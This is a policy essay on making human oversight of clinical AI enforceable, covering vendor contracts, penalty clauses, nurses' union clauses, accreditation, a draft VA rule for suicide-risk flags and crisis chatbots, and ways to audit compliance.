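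A service level is a measurable standard with a consequence for missing it. The vendor might promise to deliver the list on the first day of the month, correct reported errors within three days, and warn the hospital before retraining the model. It would reduce its fee by 10% in any month when it failed to do so. If the vendor also supplies the human reviewers, the contract could set a minimum share of planted errors they must catch.

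An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims. Vendors usually cap the amount they will cover. If the cap is one year's fee of $300,000 and a court awards a family $5 million, the hospital must pay the remaining $4.7 million. A contract can also require the hospital to indemnify the vendor. Koppel and Kreda (2009) described health-record contracts that made hospitals and clinicians responsible for errors even when the software had caused them.

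Vendors can reasonably object that they don't control how a hospital staffs its wards. This is a reason to divide responsibility according to control, making the vendor liable for software faults and the hospital liable for shifts with too few reviewers.

Patients are rarely parties to these contracts and usually can't enforce them, but a family that sues can ask for the contract and the logs as evidence. If the hospital had the right to audit the score and never used it, or told the vendor that one nurse could clear 200 flags an hour, those records would support the family's claim.

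### How large a penalty a court will enforce

A contract can also set in advance the amount owed if oversight fails. American courts enforce that amount only if it is reasonable compared with the anticipated or actual loss. English courts allow a larger amount if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to that interest.

Bauer built a formal model in September 2026 of how large that payment could be. A client can't see whether a company keeps skilled people behind its AI. A promise to pay heavily for failures helps to show that it does, because a company without such people would have to pay more often. However, the client collects only if it can prove the failure, so the payment has to exceed the loss:

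smallest useful payment, as a multiple of the loss = 1 / [p × (1 − s)]

Here p is the chance of proving an error when the reviewer and the AI work independently, and s measures how much they share mistakes because both rely on the same underlying model. Bauer assumes p is 0.78 for a scan that a radiologist reads remotely. If s is 0.4, the company must promise at least 2.14 times the loss.

The model then assumes that courts will enforce more than compensation only where such a promise could actually distinguish good companies from bad ones. This makes the law partly self-fulfilling:

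next year's enforceable multiple = 1 + u × F(m)

In this formula, m is the multiple that companies and clients now expect courts to enforce, F(m) is the share of cases in which that multiple is large enough to be useful, and u is the most that courts would add to compensation. If everyone expects compensation only, m is 1 and F(m) is zero. No promise is informative, so courts see no interest to protect and the multiple stays at 1. If expectations start high enough, they rise to the legal maximum.

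| Jurisdiction | Assumed legal maximum | Where the model settles | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 × loss | 1 | None |
| Austria | 2 × loss | 1 | None |
| England and Wales, India | 4 × loss | 1 or 4 | 1.77 |
| Germany, terms negotiated between businesses | 25 × loss | 1 or 25 | 1.53 |

Insurance also matters because a company's promise is worthless if it can't pay. Insurers began excluding generative AI from some policies in January 2026. In the model, if an English company's ability to pay stays below 1.77 times the loss for long enough, the multiple falls to 1 and remains there even after insurance cover returns.

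These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the preservation of human oversight as a legitimate interest, and a single ruling against it would make the English result the same as the American one. The English maximum comes from one dispute over interest on an unpaid loan. Bauer chose the error and provability figures rather than measuring them, and other choices put the English tipping point between 1.62 and 2.20. Software has checked part of the mathematics, but this can't show whether judges behave as the model assumes.

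English courts apply the penalty rule only to payments for breaking a contract, so a clause that sets the price can avoid it. A hospital could agree to pay $5 for each flag that a vendor's reviewer examines for at least five minutes and $1 for any other. The vendor would lose money by rushing, and the hospital wouldn't have to prove that anyone was harmed.

### What nurses' unions have won

Nurses have a more direct interest than a vendor in how a hospital reviews AI output, because they do much of the reviewing. A union contract lets them challenge management without waiting for a patient to come to harm. Several unions won clauses on AI in 2025 and 2026:

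- At NewYork-Presbyterian, a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation may use her own clinical judgement. If AI directly reduces staff numbers, the hospital and the union "will meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts". The wording comes from Schreiber (2026), in *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital*, an article for a socialist website that opposed the deal.
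- University of California nurses will have a central role in "selecting, designing, and validating new technology", according to the Daily Bruin (2025).
- Nurses at Northwell's South Shore hospital can review AI before the hospital introduces it. Pat Kane, executive director of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), calls this a first for nurses' contracts in the state.
- NewYork-Presbyterian's Brooklyn Methodist hospital agreed in 2026 to protect nurses' clinical judgement from AI, and can no longer delay grievances by rejecting arbitrators, according to NYSNA.

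Nurses at Munson Medical Center in Michigan also reached a deal with "guardrails" on AI (Interlochen Public Radio, *As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital*, 2026). An earlier contract at Mission Hospital in North Carolina went further. The union says the hospital can't use AI without union approval (Healthcare Brew, *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*).

Healthcare Brew also reports a 2024 union survey of 2,300 nurses in which 29% of respondents said they couldn't override AI with their own judgement. A union's survey of its own members may overstate the problem. Still, a nurse whose manager disciplined her for overriding a score could use the right to disagree in the NewYork-Presbyterian clause to challenge the punishment. That gives her some of the causal power that Sterz and colleagues require, though it doesn't give her more time to read the chart.

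#### Grievances and arbitration

A union that believes a hospital has broken the contract files a written complaint, called a grievance. If the two sides can't settle it, an outside arbitrator decides, and courts rarely overturn the decision.

A staffing dispute at NewYork-Presbyterian, described in Human Resources Director's *Court affirms $275,000 nurse understaffing award against New York-Presbyterian* (2026), shows how a union contract can make a commitment binding. A 2019 contract fixed the number of nurses in a cardiac intensive care unit. The hospital repeatedly fell short, and the union filed a grievance in June 2023. The hospital argued that it had tried to recruit, but the arbitrator ruled that trying was not enough and awarded the nurses about $275,000, covering only shifts that were at least three nurses short.

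A federal appeals court upheld the award in July 2026. It noted that an older contract had limited the remedy to an order to follow the staffing rules, and that the current contract did not. The nurses had waited three years, and the money compensated them rather than their patients. But they didn't have to prove that understaffing had hurt anyone, which is a large advantage over a malpractice claim.

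The arbitrator could count the nurses on each shift, but she would find it harder to decide whether nurses had played a "central role" in choosing software. A duty to "meet and discuss" is easy to satisfy without changing anything. Contracts can also contain unenforceable statements. The University of California (2026) contract has articles on new technology, grievances and arbitration, but its preamble, which affirms a commitment to equitable health care, expressly excludes itself from the grievance and arbitration procedures.

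A dispute at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, could test the new AI clauses. In May 2026 Montefiore told 12 nurses who challenged insurers' refusals to pay for care that it was eliminating their jobs. In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), a union official at the hospital said Montefiore was replacing the nurses with AI and breaking the contract they had won by striking. One of the nurses, Marilyn Shuler, asked the hospital to keep a licensed nurse on the final review.

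Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading", according to the Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*. Montefiore describes the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork but, according to Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them*, did not say whether it uses AI. Shuler later wrote that two doctors and the software had taken over the work and that the layoffs took effect on 1 September, although other accounts date them to July. Whether an arbitrator has ruled on the dispute is unconfirmed. If Montefiore's clause resembles NewYork-Presbyterian's, the hospital might comply just by holding a meeting before laying off the nurses.

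VA nurses have much less room to bargain. Federal law bars VA clinicians from bargaining over "professional conduct or competence", which includes direct patient care. VA also cancelled most of its union contracts in August 2025, following a presidential order. Unions have challenged the cancellations in court, and it is unconfirmed which contracts are now in force.

### Accreditation

The Joint Commission is a private body that sets standards for hospitals and inspects them. Most American hospitals use accreditation to show that they meet Medicare's conditions, so losing it can threaten their income. Patients and staff can complain to the Joint Commission, which may then inspect the hospital. If the Joint Commission made effective human oversight of clinical AI a condition of accreditation, the requirement could reach far more hospitals than one lawsuit or union contract.

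In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit group founded by clinicians, issued guidance on using AI responsibly. Its seven elements include governance, monitoring, bias assessment, training and voluntary reporting of safety events, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*. The guidance is not binding on hospitals, according to Yoo, Ratican and colleagues in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

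In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a certification, which is also voluntary (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). It assesses how an organisation governs AI, not individual products or uses, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman. A certified hospital may therefore have a sound AI committee and still use a poor suicide-risk score. The guidance could become stricter, since National Law Review expects it to influence future accreditation. Even while the guidance remains voluntary, a court might treat it as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

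#### Should accreditation require suicide-risk AI?

In 2026 American psychiatry residents debated whether accrediting bodies should require emergency departments to use AI to sort patients by suicide risk. Psychiatric Times published the arguments on both sides.

Supporters say that models improve on clinicians' ratings and that a mandate would force hospitals to replace outdated record systems. They also point out that clinicians often claim to have reviewed a patient's whole record when they haven't, while software could at least search all of it. Supporters add that auditors can find and correct bias in a model more easily than in thousands of individual judgements. Accreditation already requires validated screening for suicide risk, so in their view AI would only improve how hospitals carry out an existing duty.

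Opponents reply that the research is too weak for a mandate. They cite an assessment of 23 reviews of suicide-prediction AI, in which only 4% of the reviews were rated highly rigorous. They also calculate that if 1% of patients were going to have the outcome, even a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity would be right about only 8.3% of the patients it flagged. In an emergency department, a false alarm can lead to an involuntary admission.

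One of the opponents' weaker points is that AI invents facts, which is a serious problem for a chatbot but not for a model that calculates a score from existing records. Errors already in those records are a better objection.

Their argument about liability is stronger. Clinicians who face compulsory warnings soon start clicking through them, and each dismissed warning leaves a record that a lawyer can use. The hospital would have met its accreditation requirement, while the clinician would have to explain why she dismissed the warning.

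The evidence favours the opponents for now, because no trial has shown that using these models in emergency departments reduces attempts or deaths. Accreditors could instead leave the choice of tool to each hospital and require any hospital that uses a score to show that its clinicians catch the score's errors. The Joint Commission's certification already covers safeguards and monitoring, but only at hospitals that apply for it.

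## How to write an oversight commitment that can be enforced

In September 2025 Representative Budzinski asked VA to promise that it would "never use AI, including chatbots, as a substitute for frontline staff responders", according to the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs transcript. Even a clear yes would have left VA to decide what "substitute" meant. A rule based on her request would have to specify which acts it covers, who may perform them, and what happens if nobody does.

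### A first draft

The wording below is an invented example, not taken from any law, bill or VA policy. Budzinski asked only about crisis staff, but the draft also covers veterans whom REACH VET flags.

1. **Protected decisions.** VA shall not use software in place of a qualified person to decide whether to contact a flagged veteran, to talk with a veteran in crisis, or to decide what care to offer.
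2. **Qualified person.** A qualified person is a licensed clinician, or a crisis responder who has completed VA's training. One named person is responsible for each case.
3. **Time for contact.** That person shall try to reach the veteran within 14 days of a first flag, and shall decide within 14 days of a repeat flag whether to call again.
4. **Information and authority.** VA shall give that person the veteran's full record and the main reasons for the flag, and shall not penalise her for disagreeing with the software.
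5. **Emergencies.** VA may miss a deadline only if it could not predict or control the shortage of staff, acted promptly, and called in everyone scheduled to be on call.
6. **Records.** VA shall record who decided, when, what she opened and why, and shall keep the record for three years.
7. **Independent checks.** Every three months, reviewers from outside the programme shall re-examine a random sample of cases, including veterans the software did not flag.
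8. **Notice.** VA shall tell all its patients once a year that software scans their records, and shall tell anyone exchanging messages with software that no person is writing.
9. **Remedies.** Each missed deadline is a separate breach. VA shall contact the veteran within one working day of discovering it. The veteran or his family may complain to an independent examiner, who shall answer within 30 days and may award a fixed payment without proof of injury.

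The 14-day period matches VHA's current procedure. The draft names crisis responders because VA officials do not count them as providers. It makes one person responsible because two people can each assume the other is watching. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their oversight template to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

The emergency clause follows California's nurse-staffing law, which limits how many patients a hospital may assign to each nurse. According to the California Department of Public Health's *AFL 26-04* (2026), a hospital that breaks the limit avoids a penalty only if it proves all three conditions. Phoning nurses who were not scheduled to be on call doesn't count. According to Healthcare Finance News, the department has also told hospitals that a consistent pattern of understaffing is not "unpredictable". Without that rule, a clinic that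 was regularly short of staff could keep claiming emergencies.

Budzinski also asked how veterans learn about AI tools that never interact with them. Worthington answered that VA relies on publishing its inventory of AI tools. Few patients will read a list of 367 entries, so the draft requires a yearly notice to everyone. It doesn't require a letter to each flagged veteran, because the veteran might open it alone and learn that VA thinks they could kill themselves.

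Because the payment is fixed, a family does not have to prove that a missed call led to a death. A veteran could count missed calls the way the nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian counted understaffed shifts.

### Testing the draft on four hard cases

Suppose the software flags a veteran at 11 p.m. and immediately texts him to ask how he is. At 2 a.m. he replies that he has his gun out, and nobody reads the reply until morning. VA could argue that the text was an attempt to reach him, since a clinician had approved the wording months earlier. The draft also doesn't require anyone to be on duty when he answers. A ban on automated texts would solve this, but clinics would lose a cheap way to remind patients about calls and appointments. It would be better to add conditions:

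> An automated message does not count as an attempt to reach a veteran. VA may send an automated message to a flagged veteran only while a qualified person is on duty to answer replies within 15 minutes. The message shall not reveal the flag.

Sona's counsellors took about 11 minutes on average to begin outreach, so a 15-minute limit would be demanding. The last sentence protects a veteran whose partner or child picks up his phone.

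A second veteran misses an appointment. His clinic phones every patient who misses one, and now uses the risk score to order the calls. His score is low, and patients with higher scores keep joining the queue ahead of him, so the call he would have had on Tuesday comes three weeks later.

VA has not broken the draft rule, because he was never flagged and nobody decided against calling him. Forbidding software to delay any call would not work, since moving one patient up the queue moves others down. The rule needs a maximum wait instead:

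> Software may change the order in which staff contact veterans. Staff shall try to reach each veteran within seven days after the veteran joins the queue, regardless of the veteran's score. Only a qualified person who has read the veteran's record may remove the veteran from the queue or extend the deadline.

The clinic would also have to record when each veteran joined the queue, or nobody could prove that he had waited too long.

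In the third case, a clinician must clear 60 repeat flags in an hour. She can open every chart, see the reasons for every flag and disagree freely, so VA complies with the draft even though she has only one minute per veteran.

Laboratories that check cervical smears have rules about pace. American guidelines prohibit a screener from examining more than 100 slides in eight hours, or 12.5 an hour, according to *Informatics applied to cytology*. That allows 4.8 minutes a slide. Screeners may generally go faster when a computer has already selected the areas to examine. VA could make the same argument about software that summarises charts, so a limit on flags should depend on how many errors reviewers catch at a given speed. No study has established the right number of minutes for a suicide-risk review, and the figures here are provisional:

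> VA shall assign no reviewer more than six flags an hour, unless it publishes tests showing that reviewers catch at least 80% of planted errors at a faster pace. If nobody reviews a flag in time, staff shall call the veteran. The facility, not the reviewer, is responsible for a breach.

At that pace, reviewing the 60 flags would take ten hours. Without the second sentence, the clinician could review six charts and leave the other 54 veterans without a review or a call.

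In the last case, a veteran opens the crisis line's chat at a busy time, and a chatbot talks with him for 25 minutes until a responder is free. VA could argue that the chatbot took nobody's place, so the draft's phrase "in place of" is as open to dispute as Budzinski's "substitute".

The chatbot may do some good, because a veteran who gets no reply may leave. But it could also hide a shortage of staff. If VA set a response-time target for chat like the one it has for calls, a chatbot that replied instantly would let it report 100% while nobody was available. The new wording lists what the software may do:

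> While a veteran waits for a responder, software may identify itself as software, show the expected wait, give emergency numbers and ask whether he is in immediate danger. It shall not counsel him, rate his risk or write a safety plan. If he reports danger, a supervisor shall join at once. His answers may move him up the queue but not down. VA shall measure his wait from his first message until a person replies.

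This rule would prevent even a well-designed chatbot from comforting someone during a long wait, which is a real drawback. If trials showed that such conversations helped, VA should be able to change the rule.

### How to measure compliance

An auditor can check the deadlines using only timestamps, by comparing the date of a flag with the date of the first call, or the date of a veteran's first message with the date of the first reply from a person.

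It is harder to tell whether a clinician considered the case. Access logs show which parts of the record she opened and for how long. VA should publish the spread of these times as well as the average. A clinician who spent 12 seconds on each of 50 charts and five minutes on each of ten others would average one minute per chart.

#### Second reviews

Second reviews can make a service look better than it is, as cervical screening shows. Many American laboratories re-examine slides that the first screener called negative. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, report that most laboratories using this method claim to catch well over 95% of abnormal slides, while large blinded studies found a rate of around 80%. In earlier research, second readers caught only 30% of the abnormal slides that the first screener had missed at the lowest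 threshold for an abnormality, and none at higher thresholds.

Suppose 100 slides are abnormal and the first reader catches 80. A second reader who catches 30% of the 20 misses will find six, so the laboratory counts 80 out of 86 and reports a catch rate of 93%. It can correct this if it knows the second reader's own catch rate:

actual misses = misses found ÷ second reader's catch rate = 6 ÷ 0.30 = 20

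To estimate that rate, a laboratory at McGill University had one person look quickly at each slide before another, who didn't know the first result, read it in full. The laboratory then used the slides that turned out to be abnormal to measure how often the quick look missed something. Over 51,792 smears, the corrected catch rate was 85% in one period and 88% in the next. Individual screeners ranged from 64% to 100%.

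VA could do this with a sample of charts. The second reviewer would have to judge each chart without knowing the first decision, and the sample would have to include veterans whom staff called as well as those they didn't.

Renshaw and his colleagues also tested indicators that are easier to measure, such as the share of slides a screener calls abnormal. When the laboratory caught 85% of abnormal slides, screeners who called more slides abnormal also tended to catch more of the abnormal ones (a correlation of 0.83). Among 11 screeners whom the researchers chose to give a catch rate of 95%, the correlation disappeared (−0.03). Although the groups were small, the result suggests that an unusual override rate may help identify a bad service but reveal little about a good one.

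These checks need their own staff. A laboratory in Swaziland tried to re-read a sample of its negative slides but couldn't always do so because it was severely short of staff, according to *The status of cervical cytology in Swaziland, Southern Africa*.

#### Planted cases

Airports plant test cases among real ones. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the security officer whether she caught it. Many countries require this, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. At many airports, European rules bar an officer whose hit rate is too low from screening until she retrains and passes a test. Planted images also make targets less rare, and people miss more targets when they seldom see them.

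The planted images have to be convincing, because an officer who learns to recognise the fakes could score well without getting any better at finding bombs. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 planted images from an airport where officers caught 88% of them on average. The raters judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, including 65% of the images of loose items in trays and 8% of the images of bags. In earlier interviews, officers had mentioned guns lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put one. The study measured realism, not whether the system helps officers catch real threats.

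A planted chart would test very little if its first page mentioned a gun, a plan and a recent discharge. The charts also need to be equally difficult. *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* describes three test slides with the same correct answer. About 67% of examinees classified one of them correctly, compared with 92% and 94% for the other two. A clinician's score could depend on which charts she received, so VA should use planted charts to judge working conditions at a facility before it uses them to discipline anyone. It should also keep them in a separate queue, or reveal each one as soon as the clinician decides, so that no one tries to phone a veteran who doesn't exist.

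### What nurse-staffing laws achieved

A cap on flags per hour resembles a limit on patients per nurse, and the results of those limits have been mixed.

California introduced limits on the number of patients per nurse in general hospitals in 2004. A 2009 California HealthCare Foundation brief on 410 hospitals found that registered nurses' hours per patient rose in every type of hospital, but found no evident change in the length of stays or in harmful safety events. A manager's letter opposing similar limits in Minnesota included the brief as an attachment (Park Nicollet Methodist Hospital, 2023). Managers in California struggled to meet the limits "at all times", especially during meal breaks, and many created pools of nurses to provide cover. The VA would have the same difficulty with a 15-minute limit on replies.

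Massachusetts limited intensive care nurses to two patients each from 2016. *Patient Outcomes After the Introduction of Statewide Intensive Care Unit Nurse Staffing* (Law, Stevens and colleagues, 2018) compared academic hospitals in Massachusetts with those in other states. The average number of patients per nurse fell from 1.38 to 1.28 in Massachusetts and from 1.35 to 1.31 elsewhere, and the difference between these declines could be due to chance. Deaths and complications did not change relative to other states. Since the average was already well under two, the limit probably required little of most units. Law told WBUR (*Mass. Law On ICU Nurse Staffing Ratios Has Had Little Effect*, 2018) that the study measured the effect of the legislation, not of nurse staffing.

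The results from Queensland, Australia, were much better. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 hospitals subject to ratios from 2016 with 28 that were not. Two years later, patients' odds of dying within 30 days had fallen by 11% in the first group (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%) and had not changed significantly in the second. Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost. But the government chose which hospitals had to meet the ratios, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the result. According to Queensland Health, the study also excluded psychiatric patients, so it is only indirect evidence about suicide prevention.

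A limit can also fail because hospitals ignore it. In South Korea, only 63% of secondary and tertiary hospitals met a fairly lenient legal standard as of 2013, according to *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*.

California has strengthened enforcement of its nurse staffing limits. Since January 2026, the state has counted each day of a breach as a separate violation, so a night shift that is short of nurses before and after midnight counts as two. Fines start at $15,000 and rise to $30,000 for later violations (Watkins and Stone, 2026, *California Enacts Mandatory Nurse-to-Patient Staffing Ratios for Acute Psychiatric Hospitals*). State law also requires periodic unannounced inspections (SEIU 121RN, 2023, *California Department of Public Health (CDPH) Releases Guidance on Enforcement*), and the state publishes the penalties in a dataset, *Health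 Facilities State Enforcement Actions*.

California's psychiatric hospitals became subject to mandatory staffing ratios only in June 2026. Watkins and Stone report that at least four counties lost an average of 15% of their psychiatric beds in the first week, although hospitals had hired more than 1,000 nurses. Much of this information came from the hospital association, which objected to parts of the rules. Nurses' unions consider the ratios a long-overdue safety measure.

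VA could respond to a cap in a similar way, by flagging fewer veterans. The limit on flags per hour therefore needs another sentence:

> VA shall not shorten the list of flagged veterans in order to meet this limit.

### Which mechanism could carry each clause

The times in this table are rough estimates of how long it would take to get a result after a breach.

| Clause | Suitable mechanism | Who could enforce it | How fast | How it could end |
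|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected decisions | Statute | Courts, if Congress lets veterans sue | Years | Congress passes another law |
| Qualified person | VA regulation | People harmed by a breach, in court | Years | VA repeals it after public notice and comment |
| Time for contact | VHA directive, later a VA regulation | Inspector general, or a family suing for negligence | Months for an inspection, years for a lawsuit | VHA can rewrite a directive at any time |
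| Information and authority | VA regulation, or a union contract at a private hospital | Courts, or a union through arbitration | Up to about three years | VA repeals it, or the contract expires |
| Limit on flags per hour | VA regulation, or an accreditation standard | Courts, or the accrediting body | Months after a complaint to the accreditor | VA or the accreditor revises the number |
| Emergencies | The same text as the deadline | Whoever enforces the deadline | As for the deadline | As for the deadline |
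| Records | VA regulation, with logging duties in the software contract | Inspector general, or VA as the customer | Weeks under the contract | VA repeals it, or the contract ends |
| Independent checks | Condition on spending | Congress, with GAO's help | One budget year | It lapses with the funding |
| Notice | OMB memorandum | OMB | Months | OMB replaces the memorandum |
| Remedies | Statute | Veterans and families | 30 days for a complaint, years in court | Congress passes another law |

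VHA could issue the deadlines as a directive within weeks, and the directive would also make it easier for a family to sue over a missed call. The ban on software making protected decisions needs a statute because VA could otherwise withdraw it. The payments to veterans also need a statute because VA may have no authority to make them without one. Exact numbers belong in a regulation, which VA can update without waiting for Congress.

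Congress should set a deadline for VA to write that regulation. In 1999 California's legislature ordered regulators to set ratios for both general and psychiatric hospitals, but the psychiatric hospitals waited 27 years for theirs. A statute could avoid this by including default numbers that take effect if VA misses the deadline.

Some lawmakers will prefer a softer rule than an enforceable cap. By 2016, twelve American states had chosen to require staffing committees or disclosure of staffing levels, according to *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes*. A VA committee on AI oversight would be easier to create than a cap, but a veteran could not use it to prove that anyone had failed him.

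### Cost and paperwork

Reviewing the current list would require relatively few staff. At six flags an hour, 6,700 flags a month would take about 1,120 hours, or about seven full-time clinicians nationwide. If VA expanded the list to the top 5% of patients, review alone would require about 350 clinicians. Phone calls and crisis staff would add to both figures, and the crisis line would probably account for much of the cost because it runs all night. VA could phase in the rule, starting with first flags. California delayed its psychiatric staffing ratios by four months after hospitals warned that more than 800 beds would close immediately.

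The money might still do more good elsewhere, for example in therapy for patients who have already asked for it. Nobody can rule this out until VA measures what the reviews achieve.

Required paperwork may not improve care. The Massachusetts law required hospitals to adopt a tool for scoring how sick each patient was and to report four measures of quality, but Law and colleagues could not detect a benefit. If VA requires clinicians to record their reasons, they might paste the same reason into every record. Software should log times and pages, so that the clinician only has to write one sentence on why this veteran does or doesn't need a call.

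Facilities would also have to change their productivity targets. Gaube and colleagues warn that these targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. If a facility added new records but kept such a target, its clinicians would still be rewarded for hurrying, even though they had more to type.

### When to relax the rule

A rule written for today's software could block better software later. Lawmakers sometimes deal with this through a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. For this rule, a sunset would be risky because veterans could lose their protection through a stalled vote. It would be safer to keep the rule in force and put the end date on each exception:

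> VA shall review this rule every two years and whenever it replaces the model. It may relax the rule only on published evidence that independent reviewers have checked. Each relaxation ends after one year unless those reviewers confirm that the results have held.

The evidence should be stronger where a mistake could do more harm.

| Proposed change | Evidence VA would need first |
|---|---|
| Reviewers handle more than six flags an hour | Tests in which they still catch at least 80% of planted errors |
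| Software decides that a repeat flag needs no call | A randomised trial that rules out a meaningful rise in suicide attempts |
| A chatbot supports veterans who are waiting for a responder | A randomised trial, with a person monitoring every conversation, in which fewer veterans leave before getting help and self-harm does not rise |
| A chatbot handles a crisis without a responder | Success at the previous stage, then at least two independent trials with a responder ready to take over |

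A trial has to be large enough to detect harm. Suppose the software is in fact as safe as current practice, and VA wants a 90% chance of ruling out an increase of d in the share of patients who attempt suicide. If p is the share who attempt suicide under current practice, each group needs about:

21 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

If p were 5% (a hypothetical figure) and VA wanted to rule out an increase of one percentage point, it would need about 10,000 veterans in each group. REACH VET flagged 98,814 different veterans in its first four and a half years, so VA could run such a trial, but most hospitals could not.

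Deaths are too rare for the same test. In the REACH VET evaluation, 0.28% of flagged veterans died by suicide within six months. Ruling out an increase of 0.05 percentage points would take about 235,000 veterans in each group. VA would have to decide based on attempts, which may not rise and fall with deaths. If VA relaxes the rule, the independent reviewers should therefore monitor deaths and have the power to restore the original rule immediately.

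They should also decide when a software update is large enough to require new evidence. A company could replace the language model behind a chatbot the week after a successful trial, and veterans would then be talking to a system that nobody had tested.
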